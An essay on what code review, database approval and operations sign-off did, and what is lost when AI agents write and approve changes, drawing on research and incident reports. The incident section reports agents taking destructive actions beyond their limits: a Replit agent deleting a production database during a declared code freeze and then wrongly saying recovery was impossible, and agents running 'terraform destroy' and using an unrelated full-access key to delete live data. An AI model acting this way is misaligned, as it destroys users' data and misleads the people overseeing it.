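# What is lost when AI agents take over code review, database approval and operations sign-off

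## The three approvals and what agents have taken over

Most software organizations require someone other than the author to approve a change before it reaches customers, a practice called change approval. Traditionally, up to three specialists were involved: a colleague reviewed the code, a database administrator approved changes to stored data, and an operations engineer approved the release. AI agents now write a large share of the changes and have begun to approve some of them. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a cloud account.

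Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to test and staging copies. A change is any alteration to code, data structure or configuration intended for production, and its blast radius is how much of the system it can damage if it is faulty. A safety layer is any person, rule or mechanism that can stop a harmful change or limit its damage. Each of the three approvals was one safety layer in a series, and accident researchers expect every layer in such a series to have weaknesses.

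### From idea to production

A change begins as a request, such as a bug report or feature idea. A developer, or an agent instructed by one, edits a copy of the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Automated tests run, a reviewer comments, and the author revises the change until the reviewer approves it. If the change also alters the structure or content of a live database, that part is called a migration, and traditionally a database administrator reads it separately.

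*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical release sequence at a large company. A change first goes through peer review and automated tests. After the merge, the company releases it in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to go back to the previous version. One stage is the canary release, which sends the change to a small share of users and then to more only if nothing breaks.

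Code-hosting platforms can block a merge until it has a set number of approvals. Companies use that setting to enforce separation of duties, the rule that no single person or program can both make and approve a sensitive change.

### A renamed column

Suppose an online shop has an orders table with 200 million rows and a column unhelpfully named "cust". A developer wants to rename it "customer_id". The pull request contains a migration that renames the column and an edit that makes the shop's code use the new name. All tests pass.

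The code reviewer finds nothing wrong with the edit, but she remembers that a warehouse service, which another team maintains in another repository, reads the orders table under the old name to print shipping labels. The rename would stop the service from printing them, and no test in the shop's repository covers the warehouse.

The database administrator reviews the migration. Renaming a column is quick because the database only edits its catalogue and copies no rows. But in common systems such as PostgreSQL and MySQL, the rename briefly needs an exclusive lock, which means nothing else can use the table. Every evening, the finance department runs a forty-minute report that reads all 200 million rows. If the migration starts during the report, the rename waits for the report to finish, every customer's order waits behind the rename, and the checkout page hangs for up to forty minutes.

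The operations engineer checks the date. The release is planned for six on a Friday evening, when the shop's yearly sale opens. He knows this because he was on call for the last sale. A canary release would not help much, because all the shop's servers share one orders table and the rename reaches every customer at once.

Going by their job descriptions, the code reviewer and the operations engineer could both have approved this change in good conscience. A code reviewer finds defects and keeps the code readable, and the edit was correct and readable. An operations engineer confirms that the company can install, monitor and reverse a release, and this one came with a script for renaming the column back. It is less clear whether the database administrator could have approved it. A database administrator should know that a rename takes an exclusive lock, and any good checklist would include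 that, but the time when finance runs its report isn't in any manual.

This sort of protection is an implicit check, which means that a role provides it as a side effect of how people do the work, and nobody designed it or recorded it as a control. Much of it depends on what people remember. Some of it affects the author before any reviewer opens the file. Adams and colleagues list this among the functions of review at Meta: developers keep their standards up because they know a peer will look. Review also teaches people about the code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the engineers who build Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, give review two purposes: finding problems before they ship and building a shared understanding of the code across the team. The shop's reviewer knew about the shipping labels because she had once reviewed a change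 to them.

### Why human review kept pace

Reviewers had time to do all this because an experienced engineer could read a piece of code faster than a less experienced colleague could write it. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a "happy accident of relative speed". Review therefore kept up with the production of code, and the team learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's work. An agent reverses this relation by writing a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

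The reversal is abrupt. If, for illustration, a developer writes 200 lines a day and a colleague can carefully read 400 lines an hour, review takes half an hour a day. If the same developer directs agents that produce 4,000 lines a day, equally careful review takes ten hours. The queue of unreviewed code then keeps growing unless reviewers read less closely or let some code through unread.

Osmani argues from experience, but researchers have since measured the effects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events from 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to isolate the tools' effect. Agents made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached finished software because review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Adams and colleagues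 report that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than four fifths of the increase. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Under that pressure, some code may not get reviewed at all. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. He points out that Faros, which sells engineering analytics, has a commercial interest in the finding. He also comments that nobody at these companies had decided to stop reviewing.

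The relative-speed argument fits code review best. Database and release specialists kept pace because programming was expensive and few changes reached them, not because they read quickly. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that the cost of engineers' time shaped every older process for planning and shipping software. That cost was also an implicit check. Harjot Gill, head of the review vendor CodeRabbit, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code because engineering time was expensive, and that this gate has gone. Gill sells review and has reason to call it the only gate left, but his account of how ideas used to be filtered is hard to dispute. When programming cost more, someone at the shop would probably have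 asked whether a tidier column name was worth a week's work.

### Layers that were thin already

By the time agents arrived, many organizations no longer had all three specialists. From about 2009, the DevOps movement persuaded many companies to merge operations work into development teams, under a rule that Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels had stated in 2006 as "you build it, you run it". Cloud providers took over backing up and patching databases. Programming frameworks let developers write their own database migrations, and many companies kept only a few database specialists for hundreds of developers, or none.

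There were good reasons for this, including speed, and teams that ran their own software learned from its failures. But in such a company, the code reviewer would have been the only person to check the renamed column, alongside a set of automated tests. An agent that takes over from that reviewer replaces whatever remained of three roles, although the organization's records will show that it replaced one.

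### How much code agents write

The broadest measured figure for late 2026 comes from GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests there in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These numbers imply that total pull requests rose to roughly two and a half times their March level, so reviewers had more pull requests to review as well as a larger share drafted by agents. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so 40% is a minimum. It is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code.

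Counts from outside GitHub are lower. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub around the start of December and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8%. AI World (2026) looked for agents named as co-authors in a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that their share of pull requests rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The sampling error for Amplifying's figure is only about two percentage points, so the gap between it and GitHub's figure must come from what each can see. Outsiders see public projects and the signatures that agents leave on them. GitHub also has internal data, and agents probably do more of the work in private company code.

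Company statements run higher still:

- Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.
- Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges into production, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports. For Claude Code itself, Wang gives about 90%.
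- Individual engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, that AI writes all of their own code.
- Microsoft's figure is old. In April 2025 its chief executive spoke of 20% to 30% in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

These percentages are not directly comparable because they include shares of new code, shares of merged code and an engineer's account of a working day. All four companies also sell the tools in question. The direction is still clear. For estimating the percentage at an ordinary company, the measured figures are the better guide, and the laboratories are at the far end of the range.

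### Which approvals agents give

Agents have only recently moved from commenting on pull requests, which leaves the decision with a person, to approving them, which can let the code through. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a team of reviewing agents that reported bugs but did not approve anything. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot, the platform's AI assistant, could submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires. The feature is a public preview, off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths.

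Meta had gone further by May. Its system, RADAR, combines fixed rules, a statistical risk score and a language model that reads the code, and it can merge a change with no human review. Adams and colleagues report more than 535,000 changes reviewed and 331,000 merged, at up to 25,000 a day. For human-written changes, the default setting admits only the 5% with the lowest risk scores and excludes code subject to American financial-reporting law. For some agent-written changes, the limit can rise to the 50% with the lowest scores, if they come from a standard recipe that has caused no incident in the previous 60 days.

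On the Claude Code team, a classifier reads each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The stated goal, according to Wang, is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, in which case no other person has reviewed the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that billing code, the update installer and the files that control the automated tests still need a human, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. GitHub's feature lets an agent's approval count toward the same total as a person's, so a company that adopts it should check whether its rule of "two approvals" still means two people.

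Less is known about how common such arrangements are outside the largest companies. Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, while only 14% reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit paid for the survey, and relying on an agent's review can mean anything from reading its comments to accepting its decision.

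All these figures concern code. But a database migration is usually one more file in a pull request, and in many teams the release system runs it automatically after the merge. If the online shop required one approval and allowed Copilot to give it anywhere in the repository, Copilot could also approve the column's new name in the database, even though nobody had decided to hand over database approval. The shop could prevent this by withholding the migrations folder from Copilot.

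Release sign-off has changed differently at Anthropic, where tests and a staged rollout have replaced most of it. Wang describes a process in which tests run again at the merge, employees use the new version first, and customers then receive it in stages while the author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble. No operations engineer separately approves the date. A pipeline built this way would hold back the orders-table change on the evening of the sale only if someone had added a rule blocking releases that evening.

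## Before handing over code review: what it does

Before a team hands code review to an agent, it needs a list of what its human reviewers did, so it can check the agent against it. Studies since 2013 have found that most review comments are about something other than defects, although finding defects is the usual description of the job. Some of what developers value in review happens while they read or talk, and hardly appears in the comments.

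### Inspections at IBM

In 1976, Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure called inspection, which teams at IBM had been using for about three years. About four people went through a finished design or piece of code in five steps:

1. In the overview, the team learns what the program is for and how it fits together.
2. In preparation, each member studies the documents alone, along with a ranked list of the error types that recent inspections found.
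3. In the inspection meeting, one member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the work aloud and covers every branch of the logic. The others speak up when they see an error, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, records it. The team doesn't look for solutions.
4. In rework, the author fixes the errors.
5. In follow-up, the moderator confirms every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

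Fagan measured inspections by their detection efficiency, the share of all errors present that an inspection finds. The best-documented case is a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found 8 more. Nobody found another in acceptance testing or in the first six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82%. In a systems programming case, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors discovered during development.

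One inspection of systems code took 90 to 100 person-hours from overview to follow-up. The meeting covered about 150 lines of code an hour, and Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. If a developer's agents produce 4,000 lines a day, four people would have to meet for nearly 27 hours to inspect one day's output.

Fagan was reporting on his own method and warned that the results might not hold elsewhere. The Aetna count also left out errors that nobody had run into after six months. Still, he had an estimate of the errors that reviewers missed, which the later studies of pull requests lack.

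### What pull-request reviewers comment on

In pull request review, one or two colleagues read the changed lines when they have time and leave comments. There is no meeting, moderator or compulsory checklist.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter form at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for review among 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% proposed improvements such as removing unused code or making code easier to read. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as a forgotten corner case. Six concerned higher-level problems and five security.

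This is probably because a reviewer who doesn't know the code can comment on its formatting but will find it hard to see defects. Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than anything else they want from review. 82% also said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly in that it goes deeper.

Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar proportions from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability. Those numbers don't support the paper's title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments on a batch of changes, and 15 of them identify real defects. The reviewers caught five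 in six defects if the batch contained 18, but only one in ten if it contained 150.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on 12 interviews at Google and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change was 24 lines long, had one reviewer and passed review in under four hours. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. When the researchers asked developers about a particular recent review, 2 of the 44 who answered said the comments had found a bug.

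Google's developers were making about 20,000 changes every working day, so if reviewers found a bug in one change out of 22, they would find about 900 a day. Forty-four answers are far too few to support that estimate, but they do show that a check can find nothing wrong with almost every change and still be worth having.

None of these studies gives a miss rate for pull-request review, meaning the share of harmful changes that review lets through. A vendor who says that an agent catches more harmful changes than human reviewers do is comparing it with a rate that few companies are likely to have measured.

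### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release in each component of three open-source projects: the application toolkit Qt and the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. They then used regression to test whether components with weaker review had more defects, allowing for size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors, among other things.

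Reviewing every change was a weak guarantee against defects. The share of changes reviewed helped to explain later defects in only two of four releases. In the raw counts for Qt 5.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the rest, a difference that could be chance. In Qt 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%, but the share of changes reviewed was not a significant predictor of defects once the regression for that release included the other factors.

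How people reviewed was a better guide to defects. Among fully reviewed components, those where more changes went in without discussion had more defects in all three releases tested. Authors approving their own changes mattered in one release, and approvals faster than 200 lines an hour mattered in another. The largest estimate was for Qt 5.0, where the model predicted five defects in a typical component if authors had approved at least 84% of its changes themselves. The model rounds fractions up, so five is a worst case. Some of the least-discussed components existed only for compatibility with an older version of Qt, and the team may have stopped paying attention to them, which could explain both the lack of discussion and the defects.

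*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large projects had reviews with no comments. ("LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", the traditional approval.) In a manual check, superficial reviews were 3.5 times as frequent among these silent reviews as among the others. Developers also tended to add more code after a silent approval. But they did not reopen the underlying issues significantly more often, as one might expect them to if silent reviewers were letting many bad fixes through. *Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?* (2024) also found little or no correlation between bad review habits and code smells, which are patterns that make code hard to maintain.

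*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a steady share of about 14% of merged human-written pull requests in its sample of public projects had no human review. If a team's actual practice was for one colleague to approve changes without comment, it would be unfair to compare an agent with Fagan's inspections.

### Defects and bad designs

Good evidence shows that reviewers find defects, but the evidence on how many they find is poor. In Fagan's cases, they found most of the defects. The rate for pull requests is unknown, although McIntosh and colleagues give some reason to think that a discussed change is safer than one a colleague approved without discussion.

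A team that loses this function may not notice for some time, because tests catch many of the errors that break a feature outright. The remaining errors are the sort of slip that made up most of the defect comments at Microsoft, such as mishandling a refund on an order with two discount codes, a case the author didn't think of and so didn't test. Months later, the team begins to trace urgent fixes back to lines that a colleague would probably have questioned.

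The evidence that pull-request review stops bad designs is much weaker. Only six of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about high-level defects, and Google's developers disagreed about whether review was the place to discuss design. One reason may be that a pull request usually arrives with the code finished, so a reviewer who dislikes the whole approach has to ask a colleague to throw the work away. Fagan's teams, by contrast, inspected the design before anyone wrote the code.

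Reviewers sometimes suggest a better way of doing something, and managers may not know this. In the Microsoft survey, 17% of programmers gave alternative solutions as their main reason for review, while only 2% of managers mentioned them at all. A manager who plans a handover from memory could easily leave them out. Without these suggestions, an online shop might end up with three separate pieces of code that calculate delivery charges, each correct when someone added it. Any change to the charges would then have to be made in all three places, and eventually someone would miss one.

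### Knowledge, training and shared ownership

The employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand. The employee also expected review to ensure that more than one person knew each part of the code, so that the knowledge stayed in the company, and saw finding bugs as a welcome extra.

The best evidence that reviewers learn comes from Czerwonka and colleagues. When people reviewed a part of the code they had never worked with, its author found 33% of their comments useful. This rose to about 67% by the third review and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. At Google, developers had seen clearly more files than they had edited. Neither finding proves that reviewers understood the code, because authors may be kinder to reviewers they know and developers can open a file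 without understanding it. The evidence is only moderate, but it agrees with what all but one of the interviewees at Microsoft said.

It also complicates the popular compromise of having agents review routine changes and people review risky ones. A person who no longer sees the routine changes reviews the risky ones as a newcomer, and newcomers' comments were useful a third of the time. The loss shows up months after a handover, during an incident, when the engineer on call opens the failing component and learns that nobody on the team has read it. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can serve every goal of review, including sharing knowledge, by writing explanations on demand, but concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge.

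The main figure on how review trains junior developers comes from Google, where people in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues think this reflects teaching that improves people's work over time, but it could also mean that reviewers look less closely at the work of people they trust. Fagan reported that programmers who heard within days which errors they tended to make usually improved during the same project, though he gave no numbers. He also insisted that managers never use review results to appraise anyone, a rule that is easy to break when an agent keeps a searchable log of everyone's mistakes.

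An agent can give a beginner comments, probably more than a human reviewer would, but the older studies can't show whether the beginner learns as much from them. If beginners do learn less, the loss would be slow to appear. After a year, the newest developers might still be submitting the same mistakes for the agent to correct, and there might be nobody ready to take over when a senior reviewer leaves.

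Shared ownership means that more than one person can look after a component. One Microsoft manager described using review to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. A senior developer said that routine review had made people less protective of their code. These are individual accounts, and only 6% of programmers gave shared ownership as their top reason for review.

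In every release McIntosh and colleagues studied, components with more occasional contributors had more defects after release, so a team can't safely share ownership by having everyone edit everything. Review lets a second person get to know a component without changing it. If that stops, work on the component has to wait when the one person who knows it is on holiday.

### Deterrence and the record

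Developers take more care when they know that a peer will look at their code, as the engineers at Meta noted, and a manager at Microsoft wrote that having to explain code to peers raises its standard. In interviews at Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that developers expected review to provide education, maintain norms, act as a gatekeeper and prevent accidents. But none of these studies measured deterrence, which would be hard to measure because there is no record of the changes that developers decided against. The nearest thing to a measurement is the data on defects in components whose authors approved their own work.

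There is even less evidence on malicious changes, which none of the studies counted. In theory, a second approver helps because a thief with one stolen account, or a resentful employee, has to get past another person. That holds only if the other person reads the change and the author can't alter it afterwards. The late additions that Gön and colleagues counted were presumably innocent, but a dishonest author could add malicious code the same way.

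When code review becomes less of a deterrent to carelessness, people write one-line descriptions, submit bigger changes and leave out tests. Weaker deterrence against malice may not show until an audit or a theft.

Review also leaves a record of who agreed to what. Developers at Google went back to the history of a change long after its approval, and the discussion often explains why the code is the way it is. The approval itself is less informative. Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that it looks the same whether someone studied the change, someone clicked a button to unblock a colleague, or a rule merged it with nobody looking. So there is poor evidence that the record proves anyone read the code, although the evidence that a record exists is excellent. If a company lets an agent approve changes through an employee's account, an investigator could later find that employee's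 name on a faulty change the employee has never heard of.

### A checklist for the replacement

Most of the signs below are comparisons, so the team should record them before and after the handover. This need not take much time compared with review itself, which Sadowski and colleagues measured at about three hours a week per developer and Czerwonka and colleagues put at six.

| Function | What to look at | Sign that it still works |
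|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Defects that review found and defects that surfaced later, for changes from the same six months | Review's share of the total is no lower than before |
| Stopping a bad design | Proposals that someone rejected or reworked although the code ran correctly | There were some last quarter, and most came before the code was finished |
| Spreading knowledge | Ten recent changes, picked at random | Someone other than the author can explain each one without asking an agent |
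| Training juniors | Corrections to the work of first-year developers, quarter by quarter | The same corrections stop recurring, and last year's newcomers now review other people's changes |
| Shared ownership | The people who changed or reviewed each critical component in the past six months | At least two of them still work there and would agree to repair it |
| Deterring careless changes | Size, description and tests of changes as authors first submit them | They are no worse than before the handover |
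| Deterring malicious changes | Two harmless trials: one account tries to write and approve a change, and an author adds code after approval | The platform blocks the first merge and demands a new approval for the second |
| Leaving a record | An approval from six months ago | The log shows whether a person, an agent or a rule gave it, and a named person can say why the change was made |

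## Before handing over database approval: what it does

A company can usually undo a bad code release by restoring the previous version from the repository. Data is harder to recover. A database normally keeps only its current contents, so when a faulty change overwrites or deletes something, the old values survive only in backups.

Suppose the online shop releases a migration on Monday that should tidy up delivery addresses but instead blanks the flat number in 300,000 of them. The team notices on Thursday, when parcels start coming back. Going back to the old code doesn't restore the numbers. Restoring Sunday's backup would, but it would also erase several days of orders. So someone has to load the backup alongside the live database and copy the flat numbers across, skipping any address a customer has corrected since.

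Even restoring the database to an earlier state fails if nobody notices the damage soon enough. On Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent, the Core plan keeps seven days of history for production databases, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. A customer who discovers the damage more than seven days later can't restore the database to its state before the damage.

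This is why many companies had a database administrator read each migration separately.

### What a careful administrator checks

The shop plans to rename "cust" to "customer_id" in its orders table. The change takes one line of code, but a careful administrator would check five things.

The administrator checks which locks the migration takes and for how long. The rename is risky because it may have to wait for the finance report to finish, and the checkout page hangs while it waits. Some other changes hold the lock itself for a long time. In PostgreSQL, switching a column to a larger whole-number type usually makes the database rewrite every row, and nobody can read or write the table until it finishes. Building an index the ordinary way lets customers read the table but not add orders, while a slower method allows both. The administrator can also set a time limit on the wait. If the limit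 is two seconds and the finance report is still running, the database cancels the rename, the checkout page hangs for about two seconds at most, and the team tries again later. The administrator can't estimate any of these times from a test copy with a thousand rows, because almost everything finishes instantly on it.

The administrator also asks whether the old and new code can both run during the change. During a staged release, some servers run the old version and some the new. As soon as the column has its new name, every server with the old code asks for a column that no longer exists, and its orders fail. Replit warns its customers that changes of this kind need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss. The usual solution is to add the new structure, copy the data and only then remove the old structure:

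1. Add an empty "customer_id" column, which the old code ignores.
2. Release code that writes to both columns but still reads "cust".
3. Copy the existing values in small batches, so that no batch locks many rows for long. At 10,000 rows and half a second per batch, 200 million rows take just under three hours.
4. Check that the columns match, then release code that reads "customer_id".
5. When the warehouse service also reads the new column, stop writing to "cust".
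6. A few weeks later, delete "cust".

The one-line migration has become several releases spread over weeks.

The team needs a way to undo each of those steps. Up to the fourth, it can return to the previous code because "cust" still receives every new order. After the fifth, the old column goes out of date, and after the sixth, only a backup can restore it. Many migration tools let the author supply a script that reverses the change, but reversing the deletion of a column just adds an empty one, and the script reports no error. The administrator also considers what happens if a migration fails halfway. PostgreSQL can normally cancel all of its steps together, whereas MySQL saves each structural change as it goes and can leave the table half converted.

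Before an irreversible change, the administrator wants a recent backup that someone has restored in a test. The backup's age determines how much data the company would lose if the change went wrong. The test shows whether the backup works and how long customers would have to wait for a restore.

The remaining check is control over credentials, which are the passwords and keys that let a person or program write to production. If only the administrator has them, nobody can skip the review. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a developer's editing software traditionally has no standing write access to a production database, or can use that access only after a step such as a change ticket or peer review. But an agent on a developer's computer can use any key it finds there.

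An agent with good information about the database could probably check the locks, the compatibility of the code and the undo script, since those checks mostly involve reading the migration. But the pull request doesn't show whether last night's backup works or who else has the production password.

### GitLab, January 2017

People were deleting production databases long before AI agents could. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, erased nearly all of the database behind its website. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

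GitLab had a primary database that served customers and a secondary that was a continuously updated standby copy. That evening, the load on the primary rose sharply because of spam and a background job that was deleting an employee's account because a troll had reported it for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, so the engineers had to erase it and copy the primary again. The copying command hung and printed nothing useful.

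At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that files from the earlier attempts were in the way and erased the database directory again, this time on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice about the incident.

The copying command had probably been working normally. Another engineer, who wasn't there that night, later explained that it prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. GitLab's written instructions didn't mention this.

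The company then looked for its backups:

- The daily export had produced nothing. The database ran version 9.6 of PostgreSQL, but the export tool defaulted to version 9.2 and stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving server rejected because they lacked a required signature.
- GitLab had not turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
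- The engineers had already erased the secondary as part of the repair.
- An automatic copy for the staging system did exist, but it was almost 24 hours old.

GitLab was lucky that an engineer had made an extra staging copy about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Moving it back to production over slow disks took around 18 hours. The company permanently lost six hours of changes to its database, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was safe because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

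According to the postmortem, nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody owned them. One of its remedies was to "assign an owner for data durability". In *GitLab PostgresMortem*, Lesovsky responded to this with "Hire a DBA" (database administrator). Lesovsky works for a database consultancy, but looking after backups is traditionally part of a DBA's job.

No migration reviewer could have stopped the deletion, which happened during emergency maintenance late at night. An administrator could have limited the loss by trying to restore a backup in any of the preceding weeks, which would have revealed the empty backup folder. GitLab drew a similar conclusion and put most of its effort into quick recovery and clearer server labels. It chose not to forbid particular commands. It also began work on a tool for testing and reversing migrations on staging.

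### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. In July 2025, he was building an app for SaaStr by instructing Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts about the project. On 12 July, he was delighted with a prototype that had taken a few hours, and on 17 July, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July, he reported that the agent had deleted his production database.

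SaaStr says the loss was 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr says he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. By 19 July, he had found that Replit's rollback feature did work, and he got the data back.

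The missing step was the check on credentials. SaaStr had not realized that its development and production databases were the same, so the agent could write to live data during ordinary work. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. An administrator would have kept the production password away from a development tool, so the agent could not have deleted live data.

Nobody had tried a restore beforehand either. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin relied on the agent's answer instead, and he told Fortune (2025) that next time he would challenge it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but this is weak evidence of the cause because the agent wrote it afterwards and had just been wrong about the rollback.

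Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a code freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, whose DataTalks.Club offers data engineering courses, lost a database one evening holding two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

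He was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Anthropic's Claude Code. He used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

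- At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he started work on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
- He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets.
- The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the state file with one that listed the real course platform. It then ran "terraform destroy", a command that deletes whatever is in the state file, on the grounds that this would be cleaner than removing items one by one.
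- At about 11 p.m., Grigorev found the platform offline. The database, the network and the servers were gone, along with every automatic snapshot he could see.
- At about 12:30 a.m., AWS support found a snapshot that was invisible from his account. Its engineers restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

In this case, nobody read the change before it ran. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, much as a migration lists what it will do to a database. Grigorev had caught the first mistake that evening by looking at such a list. About an hour later, the destroy command ran with automatic approval. He writes that delegating these commands to the agent "removed the last safety layer".

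He also hadn't fully tested his backups and didn't know that deleting the database would delete its snapshots. An automated process now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on it to make sure it works. Building the database takes 20 to 30 minutes. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

Grigorev takes the blame. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) notes that users can set Claude Code to ask permission before it acts, but that some choose not to in order to save time. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan when the article appeared.

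### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was working on a routine task in staging. When it came across credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at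 once, without requiring confirmation.

Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, and its documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

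The customer had its data back within days. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says all of it was recovered, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane's criticism of the backups still seems fair to me, judged by what he could use at the time. He couldn't see the disaster copies, and Railway had not promised when, or whether, he could have one. A restore test before the incident would have shown him that he depended on backups stored with the data.

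PocketOS had also missed the check on credentials. Crane says he would never have stored the key if he had known what it could do, and Railway admits that its setup process didn't make the choice of access level obvious. Someone whose job was to know which keys could delete the database might have checked what this one could do. Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay before such deletions take effect (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

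### Did these firms lose a safety layer?

As far as the published accounts show, the small firms in these three incidents never had a database administrator, so an agent can't have replaced one. This counts against using the incidents as evidence about database administrators. The cases are also less alike than the headlines suggest.

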